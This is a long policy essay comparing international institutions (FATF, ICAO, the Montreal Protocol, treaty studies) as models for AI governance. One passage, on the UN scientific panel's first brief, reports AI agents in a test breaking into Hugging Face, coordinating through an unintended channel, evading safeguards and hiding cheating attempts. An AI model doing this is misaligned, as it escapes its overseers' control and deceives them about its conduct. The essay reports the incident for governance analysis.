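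This is a problem for the part of Trager's plan that relies on reading laws. He is right that an outsider can tell from California's or Beijing's published rules whether companies must report incidents. But in FATF's experience, governments deliver laws more readily than anything else expected of them, and having the laws is little evidence that they deliver the rest. Published laws may also leave out the most dangerous uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that governments often regulate those fields through unpublished documents.

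The 2023 design does better on this, because Trager and colleagues wanted to grade results as FATF does. They also proposed that the organisation monitor companies directly for governments that asked, which would help countries without their own experts. Grading results in AI would be hard, though. A FATF evaluator can count convictions, but an AI evaluator would have to judge whether a regulator's safety tests were any good, and the institutes in the Network have not yet agreed on how to run such tests.

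### Whether the lists changed anything

FATF says that by 2022 it had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and that over 60 had made the necessary changes and left the process. Some might have reformed anyway, so the count alone is weak evidence that public identification caused the changes.

The political scientist Julia Morse tried to separate the two in a 2019 article in *International Organization* and in a later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*. She found that after FATF began its present listing process, listed countries criminalized terrorist financing as FATF requires sooner than unlisted ones did. She argues that much of the pressure came from banks and investors, who treated the list as information about risk. FATF does not choose countries at random, so her comparison is weaker than an experiment, but the direction of the result fits what governments such as Côte d'Ivoire's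 have done.

Evidence on the financial damage is more mixed. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. An earlier study by Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, covering 1996 to 2014, found no general effect of listing on flows between banks. Perhaps banks became more afraid of fines over time. Or a government's fear of losing investment may be enough to make it act, whatever investors do.

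The record on reducing money laundering itself is poor, although nobody measures laundering directly. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. FATF acknowledged in 2022 that countries recover only a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds. Ronald Pol, a researcher and one of the harshest critics of anti-money-laundering rules, calculated in 2020 that the system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs banks and businesses over a hundred times what governments recover.

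Pol's figure doesn't count crimes that the rules deterred, which might be many. But even in terrorist financing, where Morse found the clearest effect on laws, Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* reports that nearly 70% of the jurisdictions FATF has assessed have major or structural deficiencies in prosecution. FATF therefore meets the test of changed behaviour, because it led governments to pass laws and banks to turn customers away, but its effect on crime may be small. An AI body with the same record would have produced many new laws and some real caution among cloud companies, but nobody could say that AI had become safer.

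### Aviation's audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has graded governments on air safety since 1999. It does not license airlines or aircraft. Its auditors ask a country's aviation authority several hundred questions, such as whether it employs enough qualified inspectors and follows up on the problems they find. The published score is the percentage of satisfactory answers, and the world average is about 70%.

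As in finance, the penalties come from countries rather than from the standards body, ICAO. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. Trager and colleagues note that it can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country's regulator does not. In practice, a downgrade usually lets airlines keep their existing US flights but not add new ones. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add US routes, while their competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored its rating that September.

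Thailand lost more after ICAO announced a significant safety concern in 2015. The Thai authority had been certifying airlines without proper checks. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the FAA downgraded the country at the end of the year. Thailand set up a new regulator and made its international airlines qualify again, grounding some of them during the checks. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not reverse its downgrade until 2025. Thailand probably would not have grounded its own airlines without the outside pressure.

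The evidence that audits prevent crashes is weaker. Flying became much safer in the decades before 1999 as well as after, and countries with high audit scores tend to be rich and have newer aircraft. Accidents are also too rare to test the effect easily. At roughly the recent world rate of about two accidents per million departures, a country with 100,000 departures a year would average one accident every five years. If an audit halved the risk, the average would fall to one every ten years, and it would take decades of data to detect the change. A similar test for AI would be harder still, because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe.

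### When everyone relies on one regulator

Grading governments works only if a good grade means that the regulator makes sound decisions. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known case where that assumption failed. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017, and most other regulators accepted its decision with limited checks of their own. Relying on the FAA is normally sensible, because it knows Boeing best and accepting its decision avoids repeating years of tests.

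The FAA had handed much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. New software on the aircraft could push the nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. A MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA afterwards estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes the crashes to commercial pressure, saying that Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations as it tried to catch up with Airbus.

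China grounded the aircraft the next day. The EU and many others followed before the FAA grounded it on 13 March. That October, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA had not properly understood the software. European regulators then insisted on their own examination and test flights, and cleared the MAX about two months after the Americans.

Under a certification scheme for AI, most countries would depend in the same way on whichever government regulates the leading developers. For most frontier models, that government is the United States, whose testing institute is small. The 737 MAX case suggests that a certificate should not stop other countries from testing models themselves, as Britain already does when it has access.

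### Who could refuse to trade with whom

FATF's lists hurt because the countries that run it control what the listed countries need, above all payments in dollars. It has mostly penalized weak states. In 2016 evaluators gave the United States the lowest mark for its rules on company ownership, but its other marks were mostly good and it was not close to being put on the grey list. Congress passed a law on company ownership in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December, which will show how frankly it treats its strongest member. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has put Russia on neither list, although Ukraine has asked it to.

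An AI body would have to use this lever on the United States and China, the two strongest countries in the field. The Korea Times puts America's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Trager responds that other countries control supplies that both need. The Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, Germany the optics, South Korea the memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials for making chips.

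Much of this has already happened to China. The Dutch government has never allowed the most advanced lithography machines to be exported there, so China cannot be threatened with losing them. Offering them as a reward for good regulation could be a strong incentive. But the United States restricts China's access to chips for reasons unrelated to how well the Chinese government supervises its developers.

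The threat is hard to take seriously against the United States. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and the Dutch machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say in who gets them. A government that stopped chip supplies to American companies would also lose its own access to the best models. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off such access when it made Anthropic withdraw two models from foreign users.

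Refusing to buy is more plausible than refusing to sell. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should open their combined markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. If a developer made $20 billion a year in profit, a quarter of it in those markets, it would pay up to $5 billion a year to stay, and outside testing costs far less. But it might leave if the rules put it six months behind a competitor. The governments would have to stay united while their own businesses complained about losing tools that foreign rivals were using.

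A rule about sales also does not cover models that are not for sale. A company could comply with every condition in Europe and India while using a far more capable system in its own laboratory to build the next one. Only its home government or an inspector could intervene.

### A club without one of the great powers

Trager would prefer to include both the United States and China from the start. He would give them permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but still hold them to the standards. He expects them to want membership if their trading partners join, since a certificate would make their technology easier to sell abroad. Wagman also thinks an understanding between the two is essential, and that only a broader coalition such as the G20 could keep up the pressure afterwards.

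Deciding by consensus would make it easier for countries to join and much harder to grade them honestly. FATF also decides by consensus, and in February 2018 China at first objected to grey-listing Pakistan, a close partner. China dropped the objection, and Pakistan spent four years on the list and passed a series of laws to get off it. China was able to give way over a partner's grade, but it is hard to imagine China or the United States agreeing to a bad grade for itself.

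A club without China would include most of the world's computing power and could enforce its rules with real penalties. But Beijing would see it as another American export-control bloc, and the race between China and the United States would continue. If the United States stayed out, the club would lack the member that made this system work in finance. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began with the richest financial centres, so outsiders had to deal with them, and China joined only in 2007.

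Without the United States or China, the club would have perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity. Trager still thinks it worth having, because it would reduce the dangers from everyone else, and American and Chinese companies would follow its rules to keep their customers. The idea has some support. LaForge and Orr count more than 30 political leaders behind the September call for an international AI institution, and they want middle powers to agree on red lines before the Geneva AI summit in June 2027. Such a club could probably improve testing of the products its members buy. But Trager concedes that his scheme could not uncover a secret government programme without chip tracking and site inspections, which it leaves out at first.

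## The UN panel, the Shanghai organisation and the Paris Call

A body that grades countries has power only if governments act on the grades. Three recent initiatives demand even less of their members, because none of them can test a model, inspect a site or punish anybody. They are the UN's scientific panel on AI and its attached yearly meeting, a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai, and the Paris Call, a declaration that governments and companies signed in November 2026 at the invitation of France's president, Emmanuel Macron. Supporters can argue that some agreements that began without real powers later acquired them, above all the one on the ozone layer.

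| | UN panel and Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Founding agreement, July 2026 | Non-binding declaration, November 2026 |
| Members | 40 experts; all 193 UN states in the Dialogue | 29 states at first, 38 by August | Six states, ten companies, four civil society groups |
| Main absentees | None, but the United States opposed the panel | No G7 or Western European founders | United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta |
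| Money and staff | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | No budget mechanism at its founding | None announced |
| Output so far | A report, a brief and a two-day meeting | New members and a Chinese offer of training | The text |

### A panel that may not recommend

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance together. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), panel members serve as individuals for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add short briefs. Their mandate excludes military AI, and they work from existing research, with no right to examine a model or a company's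 records.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States still sent an official to the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,500 written submissions to that meeting. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building up their own capacity first. The panel reported at the meeting that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

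The panel's first brief, published on 21 September, was about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for communication between agents. They got around the test's safeguards and hid their attempts to cheat. The panel partly blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.

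The brief came out quickly, about two months after the break-in ended, whereas the UN's climate panel takes five years or more over each full assessment. It was also awkward for OpenAI, a leading American company, but OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, and the panel had no power to demand anything further from it. The Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI came out within a day of the brief, too soon for the brief to have prompted it.

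A panel that only assesses evidence could still change what governments do by changing what they expect to gain from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma over testing, each government might get 3 if both test, 1 if both skip, 0 if it tests alone and 5 if it skips alone. The payoff for skipping alone might fall to 2 if the panel convinced both governments that an untested model endangers the country that built it. If *p* is the chance that the other government tests, testing then yields 3*p* and skipping yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so testing is better when *p* is above 1/2. The panel would have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without inspecting or punishing anyone, and reassurance can work in a trust dilemma because each government prefers to test if it is confident enough that the other will.

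The evidence has to persuade the two governments that matter most, though, and one of them voted against the panel. The climate panel has governments approve its summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard to disown later. The AI panel's founding resolution gives governments no such role. That probably helps the panel work fast, but it also lets any government ignore its findings.

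Even a persuaded government would need a way to turn a finding into a decision. At present the report goes to the Global Dialogue, which lasts at most two days a year and ends with a summary by its co-chairs. On 15 December 2026 the Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build political support for the next Dialogue session, in New York in May 2027. That session's co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a UN review of digital policy, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. A government could take part in all of this without changing anything at home.

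### Shanghai, Washington and choosing a side

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* names Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and South Africa among the founders. Any sovereign state can join. The organisation started without a budget mechanism, a clear list of projects or binding standards, and some members' parliaments had yet to approve their participation. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that nine more members joined in the month after the signing.

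The Shanghai organisation addresses a real gap. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Training is useful to a ministry with no AI specialists. But training does not restrain anyone, and the doctrine behind the organisation makes restraint harder. In a position paper for a UN meeting in July, China wrote that countries have "the right to independently choose their paths" in digital technology. An organisation that followed this principle could hardly tell a member not to release a model.

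The JNS opinion article *Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?* describes the Shanghai organisation as an effort to manufacture "the appearance of cooperation" while Beijing gains influence over poorer countries. The article takes an Israeli point of view, and Israel belongs to the rival American grouping, but nothing the organisation did in its first months contradicts this description.

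That grouping is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. It isn't a safety body either. It had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026, and 35 countries signed a looser statement on AI opportunity. In August, Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) described the American warning against also joining China's framework as a draft letter to these 35 countries. It is unclear whether Washington sent it.

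At that point Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups, according to AI Central's *Tug-of-War*. A person familiar with the American position told reporters this meant that most Pax Silica countries had turned China down. The small overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two groups of 24 and 29 countries picked at random from the UN's 193 members would share only three or four on average (24 × 29 ÷ 193 ≈ 3.6). The absence of every G7 country from the Shanghai list is better evidence that governments were choosing sides.

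American pressure makes membership of the Chinese organisation more informative. Joining a body that requires nothing reveals very little, but a government that joins at the risk of losing its place in the American partnership shows that it values its ties with Beijing highly, though not that it cares about AI safety.

China has built a working institution despite American opposition before. In 2015 Washington urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but Britain joined, and Germany, France and Italy followed within a week. The bank had $100 billion of authorised capital, so members gained a say in how it was lent. A thousand training places a year is a much smaller attraction, and Western governments have so far stayed out of the Shanghai organisation.

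Belonging to one camp or the other does not determine what a country does about safety. South Africa helped found the Shanghai organisation and also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call in September. Germany, a Pax Silica member, signed the call too, on the day that Donald Trump told the UN that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*. The great powers also still sign joint statements. Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) describes one on emerging technology that G20 ministers, including China's, agreed to on 2 September. It was about innovation and investment, which both sides are willing to endorse.

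### What the signatories promised in Paris

Companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside governments. Macron assembled about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) lists the signatory states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere among the companies.

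According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting but were not on the list of signatories. One Canadian news report, however, counts Japan as an endorser. Britain's absence from the list matters because the signatories want to build on the testing work of the Network, which Britain coordinates. Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, still offered the institute's expertise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

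According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories promise to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the results in a standard format in one public repository, and improve early warnings of serious incidents, including loss of control. Developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have a way to shut the models down. Governments promise to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

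Nearly every promise has a qualifier. The repository is for "non-sensitive" results, and the signatories will only study whether to create a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), outside testing applies "where appropriate", and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak. A company could refuse a tester, withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive, and still claim to have kept its promises.

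Several signatories of the Paris Call had already accepted more than the Call asks. Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. For the most capable models, the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Paris Call therefore adds little on incidents for a company that follows the code. Google also signed the code, so its absence from the Paris Call is not evidence that it reports less.

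Even an earlier voluntary pledge was firmer, because it set a deadline that outsiders could check. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, safety frameworks that defined intolerable risks. Several of the companies missed that deadline.

In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the statement's content. He thought it signalled the Canadian government's approach but would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about most of the statement. The repository is the most likely exception, because results in one format would let customers and governments compare models directly. The Paris Call will have had some practical effect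 if the repository opens with results that the companies had not published before.

### How the ozone agreement acquired limits

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its members agreed to cooperate on research, monitoring and data, but set no limit on any chemical. Thirty months later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. These gases were then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to phase CFCs out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Countries have since stopped making nearly all the chemicals the protocol lists.

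The Vienna Convention had more substance than it appears to, because it contained a procedure for adding protocols and governments were already arguing about a specific limit. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had pressed for controls on CFCs, and the European Community had resisted. The conference could not settle the dispute, so it passed a resolution to keep negotiating, with the aim of a protocol in 1987.

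In May 1985 three British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The negotiators in Montreal did not yet have proof that CFCs had caused it, but they had good reason to think CFCs would damage the ozone layer and increase skin cancer. The American government estimated that the protocol's benefits to the United States would be well over a hundred times the costs, and that the benefits would exceed the costs even if the United States cut CFCs alone. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986, when it faced regulation at home and believed it could develop substitutes.

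Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave importers a reason to join, and from 1990 richer members paid many of the poorer ones' compliance costs. Expert panels reviewed the evidence at least every four years. Members could then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bound every member without another round of ratification. There is no comparable procedure for turning the findings of the UN's AI panel into binding limits.

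Cheating was also fairly easy to detect. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, monitoring stations detected the increase and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. By 2019 emissions had fallen again. Air monitoring could not detect a secret AI training run in this way.

Governments used the same design for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and binding limits for rich countries in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified the protocol, and world emissions kept rising. Fossil fuels were far more expensive to replace than CFCs, and each country's costs of acting were much closer to its benefits.

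### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement, also take place under a framework, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members can add a protocol for each type of weapon. They agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, and agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

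The members decide by consensus, so one government can hold up all the others. But the rule can't be the whole explanation, because in 1995 the same forum, under the same rule, banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The United States had just dropped its opposition, and no major army expected such lasers to decide a war, whereas several armies expect autonomous weapons to decide one. A country that gave up autonomous weapons while a rival secretly kept them could lose badly, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person to approve each strike.

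When the need for consensus blocked stronger rules on landmines and cluster munitions, governments that wanted those rules negotiated separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A group that grew out of the Paris Call could also end up without those three countries.

As with CFCs, only a few companies make frontier AI, which makes coordination easier, and two of the most important signed in Paris. In other respects frontier AI is closer to autonomous weapons, because governments expect a large advantage from being ahead, there is no safe substitute, and violations would be hard to detect. Governments give up less by agreeing to incident warnings than to limits on capability, so a weak agreement on warnings has a better chance of growing into a binding one.

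The proposal closest to the Vienna Convention came from Singapore. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Biometric Update reports that he wants to start with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reports, and that he pointed to the IAEA for verification and to the UN's telecommunications agency for technical standards. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting the proposal and calling for a General Assembly resolution to open negotiations. If the drafters want to follow the ozone example fully, they will also need to set a date for talks on actual limits and let a majority tighten those limits later. The United States accepted majority voting on CFC limits after it had already decided that it wanted to eliminate CFCs, and neither Washington nor Beijing has made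 a comparable decision about frontier AI.

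## What studies of many treaties and organisations show

People cite the ozone agreement because it succeeded and the autonomous weapons talks because they dragged on. Both supporters and sceptics of a new AI body can nearly always find a famous example to support their view, so we can't judge from a dozen well-known cases how often such bodies work. We also need to include the obscure ones, including those that closed. Of the 561 international organisations that governments have created since 1815, 218 (39%) no longer exist, and few people could name any of these except the League of Nations.

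Studies of many treaties at once reduce this problem, but researchers can only include what somebody has managed to count.

### What 224 studies found

The largest review of treaties' effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The researchers went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. They could pool the results of 82 of these in a meta-analysis, using 199 estimates that covered 53 treaties.

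Treaties on trade and finance measurably achieved their aims. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the pooled results showed no measurable benefit. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that many treaties in these fields may simply lack rigorous studies. Some results pointed to harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit because they face few consequences for ignoring them.

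The review also compared four design features: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures, and enforcement (such as financial sanctions or expulsion). Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. This is discouraging for AI, because most existing bodies offer some transparency and little else.

But the finding about enforcement rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security did. Outside trade and finance, the analysis therefore compares two treaties that had enforcement mechanisms with 31 that didn't. Anything else unusual about those two could explain the difference.

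Nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, but Mathieu Poirier, who co-wrote the review, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked with or without them. A likely reason is that countries can raise tariffs on a trade partner that breaks the treaty, even if the treaty has no enforcement mechanism.

Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to do worse, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everybody can accept it. The trend was only suggestive, and forum size is hard to separate from subject matter because economic organisations with fewer members negotiated many of the successful trade treaties.

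Hoffman and colleagues planned to compare treaties by field, enforcement and number of countries in a protocol published in advance, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so they did not choose all these comparisons after seeing the results. A bigger worry is the common scale they used. To compare trade flows with torture, they converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that raised trade by 2% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points would score 4. One that cut pollution by 20% with a standard error of 15 percentage points would score only about 1.3, although its estimated effect is much larger. Trade studies often use data on thousands of pairs of countries, which makes their estimates precise and may account for part of trade's lead.

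Studies also found the largest effects when they measured from the date a treaty was signed. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the effects were much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty came into force. He thinks treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal while they negotiate and sign. If he is right, making AI declarations legally binding would add little. However, the same pattern would appear if governments signed when their behaviour was already improving for other reasons.

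### Living, dead and zombie organisations

A treaty can be ineffective while the organisation that runs it stays open for decades. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the political scientist Julia Gray studied 70 international economic organisations, covering 1948 to 2013. All of them had a secretariat and aimed at free trade among their members. Gray classed an organisation as dead in any year when it was missing from the standard yearbook of international organisations or listed there as inactive.

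To sort the rest, Gray used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared border or language. Gray classed an organisation as alive if it met at least once in the year and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted, and as a zombie if it kept operating but its members traded less. For example, if the model predicts $10 billion of trade among the members, and they hold two summits but trade only $9 billion, their organisation is a zombie.

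About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. They could move between categories from year to year. The Arab Maghreb Union became a zombie in 1994, when conflict among its members stopped its summits, and Gray counted it as alive again in 2013.

In a model of this kind, roughly half of all pairs of countries trade more than predicted whether or not they share an organisation, so many organisations would pass by luck. The 52% is therefore not the share of organisations that increased trade. Gray presents trade as a minimum standard and does not claim that the organisations caused it. The more useful finding is that a large share of the organisations kept meeting even though their members traded less than their geography and wealth would suggest.

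Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had more independence in practice and were in cities where good staff would want to live. The independence scale ran from 0, for no institutions above the member states, to 5, for institutions that make the main decisions. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay the US State Department gives employees for hardship there, which was nothing in Brussels, 25% in Jakarta and 50% in Freetown.

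An unattractive location could be a symptom of a body's failure rather than a cause, if governments put bodies they don't want in such cities. Gray replies that governments would hardly rent a building and hire staff for something they expected to fail, and that cities change. For example, the Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was about as well off as some other members. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the Americas, Georgetown became dangerous, and a consultants' report found that the secretariat had trouble filling its senior posts. This is a good answer about location, but the same doubt is harder to remove for independence, because governments may give more power to secretariats that are already doing well.

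Gray also expected organisations to suffer where many similar ones competed for staff and attention, but found no clear effect. That is mildly reassuring for AI, where new bodies overlap heavily. But AI bodies compete for staff mainly with AI companies, which pay more, and a pleasant city won't make up for the difference.

Zombie organisations often rename themselves to try to revive. Cooperation in Central Asia, for example, went through five versions in about twenty years. The Network took its new name during a gap in its joint exercises. In a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's activity with its own past, and distinguishes stagnation from change. Gray's example of change is the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little on trade but became an effective peacekeeper. By Gray's standard, the Network's joint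 testing has stagnated, though its written guidance might count as change.

Gray notes that a minimal organisation may be enough where states only have to coordinate and have little reason to cheat. An incident channel may be one such case, though it still needs someone to answer it.

### Shallow and deep promises

The managerial scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually keep their treaties because they negotiate terms that suit their interests, save effort by following settled rules, and generally accept that they should do what they signed. They blamed most lapses on vague wording or lack of means. They would therefore expect most members of an AI body to keep their promises. They also thought a treaty needs only enough compliance to protect what its members care about.

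The level of compliance needed would vary widely among AI agreements. An incident-reporting scheme could still be useful if members reported three-quarters of incidents, but a halt to superintelligence development could fail because of one secret project.

Downs and colleagues objected that compliance is high when promises are easy to keep, and that promises requiring larger changes in behaviour need enforcement. Suppose ten developers each test their models for 30 days before release. Without any agreement, competition and customers' demands would raise this to 38 days next year. Each day of delay costs a developer $2 million. The table compares two possible agreements.

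| | Shallow: test for 40 days | Deep: test for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that comply | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 (the others test for 38 days) |
| Average extra testing because of the agreement | 2 days | About 31 days |
| Extra cost of complying, per model | $4 million | $104 million |

The deep agreement produces over fifteen times as much extra testing as the shallow one, but looks far worse if judged only by compliance, which is perfect under the shallow agreement. A $10 million fine that was certain to be imposed would be more than enough to keep developers to the shallow agreement, but would make almost no difference to a developer tempted to break the deep one.

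The review of 53 treaties gives some support to each side. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures, which the managerial school would rely on, showed no association with success. That favours Downs and colleagues, although another possible explanation is that governments attach these undemanding features to treaties they never meant to keep. The success of trade treaties without formal enforcement fits the Chayeses' view better, unless the threat of retaliation made governments comply. The Chayeses are also plainly right that some countries lack the means to comply, and a fine will not give a ministry the specialists it needs to test a frontier model.

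### Whether treaties change states or willing states sign

A deep treaty can also seem more effective than it is if the states that sign it were already changing. The best-known argument about this concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict current payments abroad, such as payments for imports. They can't formally withdraw their acceptance, and the IMF does not directly punish countries that never accept.

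In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, countries that had signed Article VIII had restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for those that had not. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons took account of measurable differences between countries, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans. Signing then appeared to reduce the likelihood of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points. Simmons argued that governments sign to reassure markets, and that breaking the promise would damage their reputation.

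*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) found that the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. The share kept falling just after signature, then rose somewhat after about two years. The IMF usually encouraged members to remove restrictions first and asked them to sign once they had. Some countries may therefore have made the legal promise because they had already changed.

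Jana von Stein compares this with a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. If the people who take it differ from those who refuse, we learn little about the drug by comparing their health afterwards. Doctors avoid this problem by assigning the drug at random, which nobody can do with treaties.

Statistics can adjust for measured differences between countries, but a government's determination to open its economy is hard to measure. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations, for whether a country signed, whether signatories restricted payments, and whether non-signatories did. The model allowed the unmeasured influences on signing to be correlated with those on restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, which means that unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict payments. An ordinary regression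 would wrongly attribute the effect of those factors to Article VIII.

With this correction, signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screens governments. The conditions they must meet before signing are demanding enough to keep out those that don't mean to comply, so a signature is a credible signal to markets even if it does not bind anyone.

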